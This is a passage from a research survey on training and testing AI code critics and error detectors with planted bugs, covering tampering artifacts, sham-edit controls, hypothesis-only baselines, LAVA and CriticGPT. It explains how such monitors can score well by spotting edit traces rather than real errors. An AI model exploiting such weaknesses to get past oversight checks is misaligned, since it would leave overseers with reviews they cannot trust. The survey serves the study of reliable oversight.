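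The mix of errors varied by model. Missed special cases made up 24% of the labels for Codex but only 6% for CodeGen, while silly mistakes made up 8% for Codex and 15% for CodeGen. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.29, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.13 in samples of this size. An injector that perfectly reproduced CodeGen's mix would therefore still match Codex's poorly.

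The mix depends on the tasks as well. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sorts the errors of seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, into three main types and 12 subtypes. Code that ran but did the wrong thing was the most common type, and syntax errors were the rarest. The errors were distributed differently on 140 tasks from recent real projects than on standard benchmarks. The type counts in *BugPilot*, which a later section covers, come from a more recent coding agent.

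### How human are they?

Tambon and colleagues considered most of their patterns unlike human bugs. The exceptions were misinterpretations and missed special cases, which together made up 36% of the labels. The 34 practitioners and researchers they surveyed also rated these two as the most complex. One respondent said they would also be likely to forget the special case of IPv6, a newer type of internet address.

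This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Tambon and colleagues didn't sort human bugs using the same ten patterns. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because their functions were unedited first attempts. A programmer who calls a function that doesn't exist gets a warning from the editor or an error on the first run, and fixes it before anyone else sees the code. If a model could run and correct its code, some of the least human-looking errors would probably disappear.

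Other research finds that models often repeat human bugs exactly. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 historical bugs from Java projects. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line, asked them to continue, and compared the first line each model wrote with the historical bug and its fix. GPT-3.5 repeated the original programmer's mix-up of `p1` and `p2`.

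Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. The rate ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o, and a simple average of the seven rates is about 37%. Guo and colleagues did not run the code. They counted a line as a bug only if it was more similar to the old bug than to the fix, so these rates leave out completely new kinds of error. For GPT-4o, 34% of lines resembled neither version, and some of those may well have been wrong. Across all 546 attempts, GPT-4o reproduced the old bug exactly 152 times and the fix 151 times.

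Memorization is a likely cause of many of these repeats. Guo and colleagues found similar patterns with newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, but GPT-4o's training data extended to about the end of that period, so it may have memorized those bugs too. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched for their Java bugs and the fixes in a large public collection of code used to train the models, and found neither the bug nor the fix for 67% of the pairs. Models repeated a bug more often when the training data contained it, while having seen the fix helped only slightly.

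Models thus write some of the same bugs as people, partly because they learned from people's code. They also write bugs that people rarely leave in finished work, such as unrequested additions and invented functions. Planting human-like bugs can prepare a critic for the shared bugs, but it leaves out the others unless the injector plants them deliberately.

### Why researchers still plant bugs

*Tricky²* acknowledges that natural model errors would be more realistic than planted ones. To study programs that contain both human and model errors, it started with 3,043 faulty programs that people had written for programming contests, plus 1,361 corrected ones. GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each added one bug to every program, producing 8,808 new faulty programs. The paper describes collecting natural model errors on this scale as infeasible, because records rarely show which code a model wrote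 and much of the relevant code is private.

Human bugs can also be hard to collect. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an earlier attempt that reproduced only 52% of the faults in curated collections of deep-learning bugs.

Planting the errors in *Tricky²* had drawbacks, however. The prompt listed five types of error without saying how many of each to produce, so the proportions reflect what the two models produced when asked to break something. People wrote the surrounding code, so it doesn't resemble a model's own work. The automatic checks covered only syntax and compilation, so some of the "bugs" may not have changed what the program does.

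The argument from missing records is convincing for code inside companies, but less so for contest problems that come with tests. Researchers could ask a model to solve each problem and keep the programs that fail, much as Tambon and colleagues used failed attempts at their Python tasks. They would get fewer bugs from a strong model, and someone would still have to work out what was wrong with each program.

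## Traces of tampering that a detector can use instead of finding the error

Planting an error can leave traces, called tampering artifacts. These include changes of style and mismatches, such as an old comment that no longer fits the edited code. A detector that relies on these traces will do well on planted errors but badly on natural ones, which don't have them.

Some traces are obvious. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples from DebugBench, a test set with bugs planted by GPT-4. One bug involves a string that reads "bug introduction", and another has the comment "Here is the bug" beside it. Some newer prompts forbid such clues. The prompt in *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces programming tasks, bans comments that reveal the bug, and the one in *Tricky²* bans any change to comments or formatting. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates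 the realism of bugs planted in machine-learning code. The lowest-rated bugs are open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it. The highest-rated ones look like honest mistakes, such as returning the order of a sort where the task needs ranks.

Leaving the comments and names alone can create a different artifact. In the list function from the first section, the injector changed `intersection` to `union` but still stored the result in a variable called `shared`, so the name now contradicts the code. The mismatch is a fair clue, and natural code has outdated names too. But a model that had misunderstood the task would probably have picked a name that fit its misunderstanding.

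Worked solutions have the same problem. Suppose a solution calculates 12 × 4 = 48 and then 48 + 5 = 53. If an injector changes only the first result to 46, the next line still uses 48, and a detector only has to notice the mismatch. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this by recalculating every step after the planted error, so the next line becomes 46 + 5 = 51.

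A planted edit can also stand out as an unlikely token. Mahmud contrasts a swapped operator, which is a single visible change, with a model's own bug, which sits in code generated to look right. Injectors also tend to repeat the same kinds of edits. If one usually edits the last loop and often changes `<` to `<=`, a detector can just flag every `<=` in a last loop.

Some superficial clues, such as answer length, also occur with natural errors. In a set of 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that answers with made-up content averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. A detector could do well on these pairs by counting words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers also tend to be longer when a model is trying to answer correctly, so length may still work on natural errors, though it is a poor substitute for checking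 facts.

### High scores without judging correctness

Suppose a trace appears in a share $t$ of answers with planted errors and a share $u$ of clean answers. A detector that flags the trace and ignores everything else has a recall of $t$ and a false alarm rate of $u$. If half the test answers are clean, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,t + (1-u)\,] .$$

With $t = 0.8$ and $u = 0.05$, that is 87.5%. Natural errors should have the trace about as often as clean answers do, so the detector would find about 5% of them.

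Training encourages a detector to rely on the trace whenever the trace is easier to learn than the error. If the trace were in every planted answer and no clean one, a detector that had learned it would gain nothing from also learning to judge correctness. In the example, 20% of planted errors lack the trace, so the detector would still gain something from learning to judge correctness.

*Truth over Tricks* (2025) shows this effect in misinformation detectors. After the detectors trained on data that included misinformation with an added sentiment cue, their accuracy on an unrelated task, classifying the sentiment of ordinary texts, rose by up to 26.7%. They had learned to treat sentiment as a sign of falsehood.

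### The precedent of natural language inference

Researchers found this problem years earlier in natural language inference, a language understanding task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. For the SNLI dataset, paid workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. This resembles planting errors, because the workers wrote false sentences on purpose.

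In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the task should be close to guesswork, but the classifier got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it got about 53%, compared with 35%.

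The workers had habits. To contradict a premise, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose for the activity. Sentences that had to be true were usually shorter, so length was also a clue. Some habits may have come from the instructions, which gave the example of two dogs running through a field and offered "There are animals outdoors" as a true statement. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with true hypotheses. A prompt that shows an injector a few sample bugs could create similar habits.

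Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into those the classifier had answered correctly and those it hadn't. The best of three full models, which saw both sentences, scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. The gap suggests that the full models used the same clues as the classifier, although some questions may be easy for legitimate reasons. But 73% is far above chance, so the models had also learned something besides those clues.

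*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one it scored 87%, higher than the best published result for a model that saw both the premise and the hypothesis. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written sentences to fit a label. Automatic edits also left clues. In one dataset, they replaced single words with unsuitable ones, producing sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", which a model can reject without seeing the premise.

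Removing the easy examples may not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction. They suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) keeps all the examples but gives less weight to those with strong artifacts.

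### Classifiers for tampered code

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's code by hand and asked them to confirm that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. To check the bugs for obvious artifacts, the researchers then trained language models of different sizes to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code.

McAleese and colleagues trained the classifiers on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the log-probability that each input was good. Training minimized the log-loss, which is high for confident mistakes. Giving the correct label a probability of 90% results in a loss of 0.11, while giving it 10% results in a loss of 2.30. To make the classifiers as strong as possible, they added a large amount of good and bad code from other sources and tuned the mix for the best validation results on the tampering task.

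Small models struggled to detect the planted bugs, even though the examples were split evenly between tampered and untampered. Performance improved smoothly with model size. McAleese and colleagues took this to confirm that there was no trivial way to detect the bugs. That seems right for crude artifacts, since even a small model would learn to spot a comment announcing the bug.

The success of the larger models is harder to interpret. A larger model is better at finding bugs, but it is also better at recognising that a line doesn't look like ChatGPT's work, and either ability would produce the same improvement with scale. The training mix doesn't show which ability was responsible. Code from other sources probably lacked the contractors' particular quirks, which would push a classifier towards detecting real bugs. But tuning the mix for the tampering task would favour anything that improved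 performance on it, including reliance on those quirks.

McAleese and colleagues also used the classifiers to study a question raised by Saunders and colleagues, which was whether a model that can tell that an answer is flawed can also explain the flaw to a person. If a classifier recognizes many bad answers that a critic can't explain, the critic is failing to report information the model has. The classifiers' scores were not especially good at predicting how the critics would do. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug around 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to find out what information a model has.

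The 54% is also some evidence that the critics were doing more than spotting artifacts. If those programs had contained a strong trace, a large classifier trained to detect tampering should have found it. But the figure doesn't cover the other 90% of cases, where artifacts may have helped the critics. It also doesn't mean that critics are better detectors overall, because the classifier had to give a single verdict, while a critic could make several comments and succeed if one matched.

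### Sham edits

To test whether a detector responds to errors or to editing, researchers can make harmless edits to clean answers. These sham edits should come from the same injector and resemble the harmful ones in size, place and style. The trace detector in the earlier example scored 87.5% against untouched answers. If sham edits left the trace in 80% of clean answers, it would flag clean answers as often as those with planted errors, and its accuracy would drop to 50%. Adding sham edits to the training data should also help, because the trace would no longer predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues suggested this kind of balancing.

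Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used this control to test AI systems that review scientific papers. From 133 published papers, they made 391 versions with damaged logic and 540 with harmless changes to grammar, spelling or layout. The damaging edits included turning a correlation into a causal claim and lowering a result without changing the conclusion drawn from it. They then measured how much the reviews of each version differed from those of the original in the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score.

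None of the AI reviewers reacted significantly more to damaged logic than to harmless edits. The test was able to detect a real reaction, since it did so for a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw. Harmless edits alone changed the reviews a great deal. Depending on the system, a review of a harmlessly edited paper shared only 27% to 57% of its claims with the review of the original. Without the harmless edits as a control, it would have been easy to mistake such changes for a response to the flaws.

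The systems in the study used models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, which are now old. The control was also imperfect, because switching sentences between active and passive voice is not much like rewriting a scientific claim. A detector could have told the two kinds of edit apart without judging the logic. A closer control would change a result and then correct every conclusion that depends on it.

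The choice of sham edit can affect a test's outcome, because a detector that passes with reworded sentences may still fail with reordered steps. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that two models that judge each step of a solution, called step checkers, reliably ignored changes of style but were inconsistent at catching faulty logic. In *EST-PRM* (2026), however, changes to a solution's structure affected step checkers' scores even though the solution remained equally correct.

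Researchers can also apply harmless edits to the faulty answer. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) describes a test in which a model that has already located a bug has to find it again after the program is changed in ways that don't affect what it does. If the model can't, its first success probably depended on something superficial.

### Hiding part of the input

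The test that exposed artifacts in SNLI also works for critics. If a detector can tell good answers from bad ones without seeing the task or the source, it may be using an artifact. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to three collections of planted errors in summaries. A classifier that saw each summary without its source document was right 82% of the time on FactCC, whose errors come from rules; 78% on DocNLI, where a language model had replaced words; and 69% on the paper's own dataset, which uses a model trained to fill gaps with plausible but wrong information. Guessing would have scored 50% to 54%.

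Falsesum had the weakest clues and was also the best training data for finding real errors in model-written summaries. Detectors trained with it averaged 74% across four tests, compared with 69% for FactCC and 55% for DocNLI. But FactCC had the strongest clues and still did much better than DocNLI, so the strength of the clues can't fully explain the results. Utama and colleagues attribute much of Falsesum's advantage to its greater variety of errors.

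For code, a detector's success when the task is hidden is less suspicious, because some bugs are visible in the code alone. If the restricted detector finds natural errors equally well in the same test, the clue it relies on isn't specific to planted errors.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the question barely changed the scores reward models gave to solutions, while removing steps from the solutions changed them a lot. A reward model used as a checker might therefore catch a planted step that clashes with the next line but miss a natural error in which the solving model misread the question and then reasoned consistently to the end.

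*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested an even cruder detector on HaluEval, a popular test for hallucinations (made-up content) in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers. The detector compared only the wording of each answer with that of a reference answer. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random bad answer higher than a random good one, was 0.98 on HaluEval but about 0.5, which is chance, on two collections of answers that models had written freely. The detector had access to the reference answer, so the result shows that wording was enough to do well on HaluEval, not that more sophisticated detectors relied on it. However, when the paper tested 22 such detectors on RAGTruth, one of the freely written collections, all of them scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

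A trace can exist without a model learning to use it. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, studied multiple-choice questions in which the correct option came from a real document and a model had written the wrong ones. A classifier using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, reached an AUROC of only 0.56 at telling correct options from wrong ones. Xin then trained one model on the original questions and another on a version with all the options paraphrased. For code, Xin only renamed variables and changed the formatting and comments, because a paraphrasing model might have repaired the bugs.

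If the first model had learned to recognize original wording, a wrong option that kept this wording should have misled it more than it misled the second model. Instead, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7 for the second. This is weak evidence that the trace was harmless, because neither model learned much. They scored 28% and 30% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%.

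### A different injector

A detector that relies on traces specific to one error-planting model should do worse on errors planted by another. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluPeer*, using false claims planted in peer reviews. They trained detectors on errors from Qwen3-32B, then tested them on errors from Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

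This makes it unlikely that the detectors depended on quirks of Qwen, but the three injectors may have shared quirks because they all followed the same list of error types and the same procedure. People had written the original reviews, so a detector could also have learned to flag any sentence that a language model had rewritten. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained only on hypotheses from one language model did much better on hypotheses from other models than on SNLI's human-written ones, which suggests that the models share habits. A stronger test would use a different kind of injector, such as a person.

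Lin and colleagues also tried their detector on 1,161 untouched reviews, in which annotators had found 20 naturally occurring false claims. It caught all 20, so it can't have been relying entirely on signs of a model's editing. But it also wrongly flagged roughly 250 reviews, a false alarm rate of 22.1%.

### Scoring the explanation

A detector that only recognizes an artifact can flag a bad answer but can't explain what is wrong with it. Artifacts are therefore less useful when the detector has to explain the error, as when McAleese and colleagues checked critiques against reference bugs. For detectors that don't write critiques, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends having them highlight the incorrect part of the answer, but this is a weaker check because an artifact is often in the same place as the error.

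A critic that fully explains a planted bug may still have found it through an artifact of the edit. It may notice an odd-looking line, and working out what is wrong with one line is much easier than finding a bug among hundreds. The critic would still understand the bug, but it would have no such hint when looking for a natural one. Researchers could test for this by making sham edits elsewhere in the same faulty program. If the critic then misses the planted bug more often, it was probably using traces of the edit to find it.

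## The same reviewers tested on planted and on natural errors

Mahmud tested more directly whether planted errors are easier to catch, by giving the same reviewers both planted and natural errors and counting the misses. The reviewers were twelve language models, and they reviewed short modules of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each reviewer saw a specification and one module, and had to judge, without running the module, whether it was correct or buggy.

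For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had three versions of the module: a correct reference, a mutant with one operator or value changed, and a version with a natural bug that a version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder had made while attempting the task. The 12 reviewers gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed the natural bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the mutation in 9 (1.8%).

They also reviewed the correct references twice, once alongside each set of bugs, and wrongly rejected 22% the first time and 21% the second. So they didn't catch more mutants just because they were rejecting more code in that run. The reviewers missed natural bugs three times as often as mutants, but recall was high on both, at 94.4% for natural bugs and 98.2% for mutants. A test with these mutants alone would have overstated recall on natural bugs by about four percentage points.

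### Why the designs had to match

Natural bugs tend to come from harder tasks, which can make the bugs look harder to repair than they are. Zhu and Ranawat (2026), in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, assembled the collection from which Mahmud took both the mutants and Qwen's bugs, and asked models to repair them. GPT-5.5 repaired 78 of 79 mutants but only 81.5% of 260 natural failures. Given only the specifications for the natural failures, without the faulty code, it wrote a correct module 76.9% of the time. Many of those tasks were evidently difficult for it with or without a bug to fix, so the gap in repair rates is weak evidence that natural bugs are harder to repair. Mahmud's comparison avoids this problem because each pair of bugs shares a specification.

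Another difference is that the mutants are in the benchmark's reference code, while the natural bugs are in code written by Qwen2.5-Coder. The references are public, so a reviewer that remembered one might notice a changed operator without working through the logic. But the reviewers rejected more than a fifth of these references as buggy, so they can't have remembered them very well.

The choice of mutation rules also affects how hard the mutants are to catch. In the full set of 50 mutants, reviewers missed 5.0% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, but only 0.8% of the rest. If Mahmud had used only that rule, the mutants might have been about as hard to catch as the natural bugs.

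### Twelve reviewers but only 42 bugs

Mahmud reports that the difference in misses is highly significant (p < 0.001), using a test that treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent. The pairs aren't independent, because all 12 models read the same 42 natural bugs, and several models can miss the same hard bug. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for nine of the 28 misses on natural bugs. The other 11 models together missed 19 natural bugs and 5 mutants, and none of these models missed more than three natural bugs. Those 19 misses could therefore come from as few as three designs. Treating each design as a single observation would be safer.

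There is very little evidence about any one model. Ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than mutants, but for nine of those ten the difference was only one to three verdicts. Differences of that size can arise by chance. For example, o4-mini wrongly rejected six references in one run and three in the other, although the code was identical. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets.

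### A blind spot that came from the tests

Mahmud's test oracle, the part that decides whether a program's output is right, was a simulator that compared each module's output with the reference's. In six of the original 120 pairs, the supposedly buggy module was equivalent to the reference and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Three of the six contained an explicit delay, which made the output lag slightly behind the test's clock.

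All three pairs came from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder that supplied only ten of the pairs. Most reviewers approved these three and so seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the model's bugs. After Mahmud removed the three pairs, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of the model's bugs. Across the benchmark, the six faulty pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses.

Natural errors are especially vulnerable to this problem because a failed test is often the only evidence that they are errors, while a planted error also comes with a record of what changed. But a bad oracle can distort results on planted errors too. When Zhu and Ranawat gave GPT-5.5 the specification along with each mutant, the number of successful repairs appeared to fall from 60 of 79 to 51. When the simulator ignored the first clock cycle, adding the specification raised the number from 72 to 78.

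### From 0.847 to 0.066

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports a far larger gap. Five models reviewed 100 code changes with bugs planted by rule and 50 real pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs in well-known open-source projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. The other four scored between 0.007 and 0.050 on the real pull requests.

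The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones. The data therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of origin, although the paper calls length the dominant predictor of performance. All 92 changes under 10 lines had planted bugs, and all 48 changes over 50 lines were real. Only ten fell in between, two of them real. Haiku did best on these ten, but they are too few to separate the two effects.

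The labels for the real bugs are a bigger problem. A script marked every passage that the fix removed or altered as a bug location, so tidying and reformatting counted as bugs too. The totals imply more than four labels per pull request, but Haiku made two comments on average, so it would have missed more than half of the labels even if every comment had been right. The paper also doesn't mention reversing the fixes before the review. If the models saw the fixes as merged, they had to find bugs that the new code no longer contained.

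At least one of the reported results can't be right. Haiku's recall across all 150 changes is 0.293, but it drops to 0.226 when Claude Sonnet 4.6's comments are added to Haiku's. Adding comments can't undo a match, so the scoring must have differed between the two calculations.

As a check on its headline figure, the paper also reports Haiku's results on an outside benchmark of 50 other real pull requests, with 136 comments that people had selected as correct. Haiku scored 0.364, with 41.2% recall and 32.6% precision. According to the paper, these pull requests were also large, so better labels probably account for much of the improvement from 0.066. The score is still less than half of 0.847, but that gap combines the effects of planting, length, different projects and a different judge.

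One of the three authors works for VibeOps, which sells automated code review, and all five models used the company's prompt. This is a potential conflict of interest, although a finding that such reviewers fail on real code is unlikely to help the company's sales.

### An auditor that caught nearly every planted bug

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports another large gap, this time on short Python functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 benchmark problems, and Dong kept the 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, then read each of these solutions eight times. Dong counted a solution as flagged if any reading raised a serious objection.

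The auditor flagged 33 of the 110 natural bugs (30%) and 16% of a sample of correct solutions. In a separate set, it flagged 90 of 92 programs with planted bugs (98%) and 11 of the 92 unmodified originals (12%). The filter used to select the planted bugs may have favoured easy ones, since the auditor flagged only 31 of the 40 that the filter rejected. With those included, the auditor still flagged 121 of 132 (92%).

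Dong doesn't treat this as a fair comparison of natural and planted bugs. The two sets shared no problems, and a model could tell them apart 96.7% of the time for reasons Dong could not identify. The natural bugs had also survived the visible tests, so the easiest ones were already gone.

Another explanation is that many of the natural "bugs" came from vague specifications. Two models judged that for 68 of the 110, the task description didn't settle what the hidden test expected, which gave auditors little basis for flagging them. Across twenty readings, three different auditors flagged 29 of the remaining 42 (69%), but they also flagged 36% of correct solutions. Vague specifications therefore explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The judgments about vagueness are uncertain, because Dong collected them after seeing the results and one of the two judges was the AI agent that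 had designed and run the studies.

In the work on scientific code, recall on natural errors varied with how the prompt described the task. Haiku wrote programs for SciCode, a benchmark of research problems split into steps, and 81 of the programs failed tests that scientists had written. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. When it presented only the current step, the figures for the same programs fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. A comparison between planted and natural errors could easily be misleading if the two sets came with differently worded tasks.

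Planted errors weren't always easy for this auditor either. Dong put faults into 140 small tables of scientific data, and the auditor flagged 65 of the tables (46%). It missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with shuffled values in the target column. Detecting either fault requires comparing many rows, which is difficult for a model that only reads the table.

Dong also read every objection to the supposedly clean items. The auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports of scientific results that were meant to be correct, and eight of those objections pointed to real mistakes Dong had made in building the reports. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have given three times the true number.

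### Scientific papers

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well 22 models find mismatches between scientific papers and their code, such as a paper that describes one loss function and code that uses another. The test included 92 real mismatches, collected from GitHub issues and published attempts to reproduce results. GPT-5 created another 543, mostly by editing the code. No model found more than 46.7% of the real mismatches, whereas GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted ones.

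GPT-5's recall was disproportionately high on the planted mismatches it had created itself. Yet the models ranked in much the same order on the real and planted sets. The correlation between recall on the two sets was 0.94, and it rose to 0.98 without the GPT-5 family. Baumgärtner and Gurevych therefore recommend the planted set for comparing models and the real set for measuring how good they are. However, the correlation covers models of very different strength, so models of similar strength may still rank in the wrong order on the planted set.

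Some of the gap arises because planted and real mismatches differ in type. The code did something different from what the paper described in 78% of the planted cases, compared with 55% of the real ones. The hardest cases, in which the code had an important step that the paper never mentioned, made up half of the real mismatches from reproduction reports.

The planted mismatches were also easier than the real ones to spot without the paper. When the leading models saw only the code, they lost an average of 48% of their recall on real mismatches and 31% on planted ones. This may be partly because editing the code left traces, such as comments that no longer fit it.

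Many errors planted in papers are deliberate contradictions. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), "a 2.25× speed-up" becomes "a 2.5× speed-up" in one part of a paper, while the results still give 2.25. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two numbers. If the researchers had measured the speed-up wrongly, the paper would probably give the same wrong figure throughout.

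But planted errors in papers can also be hard to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors that undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified only 39.1% of the errors even with ten guesses per paper. Planted errors can even be harder to find than natural ones, as were the bugs that contractors inserted to train CriticGPT.

### LAVA and planted vulnerabilities

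Security researchers had a similar debate about tools that search programs for vulnerabilities. In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) wanted a large supply of known bugs to measure how many such tools miss. Real bugs were scarce: an earlier team had needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented ones, and the price of a new exploitable bug started in the mid five figures. LAVA could plant a bug in a 13,000-line program in about 15 seconds.

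LAVA first runs the program and looks for bytes of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It then finds a later operation that could become dangerous, and makes it go wrong if those bytes have one particular value. In this example from the paper, `memcpy` copies data to the memory address `d`, and `b` holds four unused bytes of the input:

```c
memcpy(d, s, n + c);                          // original
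memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n + c);  // with planted bug
```

The number `0x6c617661` spells "lava" in ASCII. If `b` has this value, the program writes to the wrong part of memory. Otherwise the added term is zero and the program works as before. A tool that guesses four bytes at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the bug.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues argued that such bugs were realistic because they lay deep inside real programs and could be triggered by real inputs. The bugs also seemed hard to find, since many popular tools detected only 2% of them, according to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*.

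But fairly simple techniques soon found all the bugs in LAVA-M, a popular test set made with LAVA, according to experiments cited in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018). One technique collects the constants in a program and tries them as inputs. Another splits the comparison so that the tool can guess one byte at a time, which takes at most 1,024 guesses for four bytes. These techniques work on real code that checks for fixed values, but many real vulnerabilities have no such trigger. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) lists later findings that LAVA's bugs were unlike real vulnerabilities and encouraged overfitting.

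*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* describes the most extensive test on both kinds of error. Eight fuzzers ran for more than 80 years of total processor time. In 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, they found 828 of 978 planted bugs. Three of the original programs also contained 50 known natural vulnerabilities, and the fuzzers found none of them.

Part of this gap may exist because the planted bugs were on the main path. The natural vulnerabilities may also have been an unusually hard sample, because testing had presumably caught many easier bugs before the programs were released. Newer versions of LAVA plant bugs whose triggers depend on an equation relating three separate parts of the input. These took more effort to find, but they were still much easier to find than the natural ones.

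## A code critic trained on human-inserted bugs

The reviewers in the last section were general-purpose models and bug-finding tools, so those comparisons couldn't measure whether training on planted bugs helps a critic catch natural ones. The main direct test of this in code is still CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in June 2024. McAleese and colleagues trained it mostly on bugs that people had planted, then had people judge its critiques of both planted and natural bugs. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 and is now far behind current models, so its results are useful here as evidence about training data, not about how good critics can be.

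### From planted bug to trained critic

Almost all the material came from the questions and answers that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The answers were short, averaging 300 to 400 tokens.

Contractors edited the code to insert subtle bugs and explained each one in writing, as if they had caught it in a code review. They also tested each bug on an existing critic, which had to miss it in at least one of three critiques. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find. They updated the critic twice during this process, so the contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

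The rule removes the most obvious bugs, but it can still let through bugs that the critic usually catches. If a critic catches a bug with probability $c$ on each of three independent attempts, the bug passes with probability $1 - c^3$. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 88% of the time, one that it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time, and one that it catches 99% of the time passes about 3% of the time.

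The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the edited code. Models had written three, and the fourth was the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique on a seven-point scale for whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, although they sometimes preferred a model's. In the later tests, nobody rated their own critique.

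McAleese and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rank a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Some of the training data was unmodified answers with no described bug, but the large majority came from tampering.

### Two sets of known bugs

One test set consisted of planted bugs held back from training. The other contained natural bugs, which McAleese and colleagues call "Human Detected Bugs". These came from programming tasks in ChatGPT's ordinary training process where a rater had given ChatGPT's answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

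The planted bugs here were harder to find than the natural ones, the reverse of most comparisons in the last section. Human reviewers wrote comprehensive critiques more often for the natural bugs, and raters considered the planted bugs more severe. This is partly because the contractors were trying to write bugs that are hard to find, whereas a person had already caught every natural bug in the test.

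This selection limits what success on the natural set can show. Suppose half of a model's bugs are easy and half are hard, and raters catch 60% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. Of every 100 bugs, they catch 30 easy ones and 5 hard ones, so about 86% of the resulting test set is easy. A critic that catches 80% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones would catch 73% of the bugs in this test set but only 55% of all the model's bugs. The test set leaves out the bugs that raters miss, which are the ones they most need a critic to find.

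Selection by people can also change the mix of types. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that coding agents found in software projects with bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. The agents more often reported local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. The maintainers' bugs more often involved incomplete handling of inputs or errors in the public interface, the part of the code that other programs use. A panel of language models judged most of the agents' findings that matched no known bug to be valid.

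Repeated review doesn't necessarily find every issue. In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), people examined the same 50 pull requests several times, and each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that the list was nearly complete. Automatic reviewers also raised 41 groups of concerns that were absent from the human list, each flagged by at least three tools.

### Results on natural bugs

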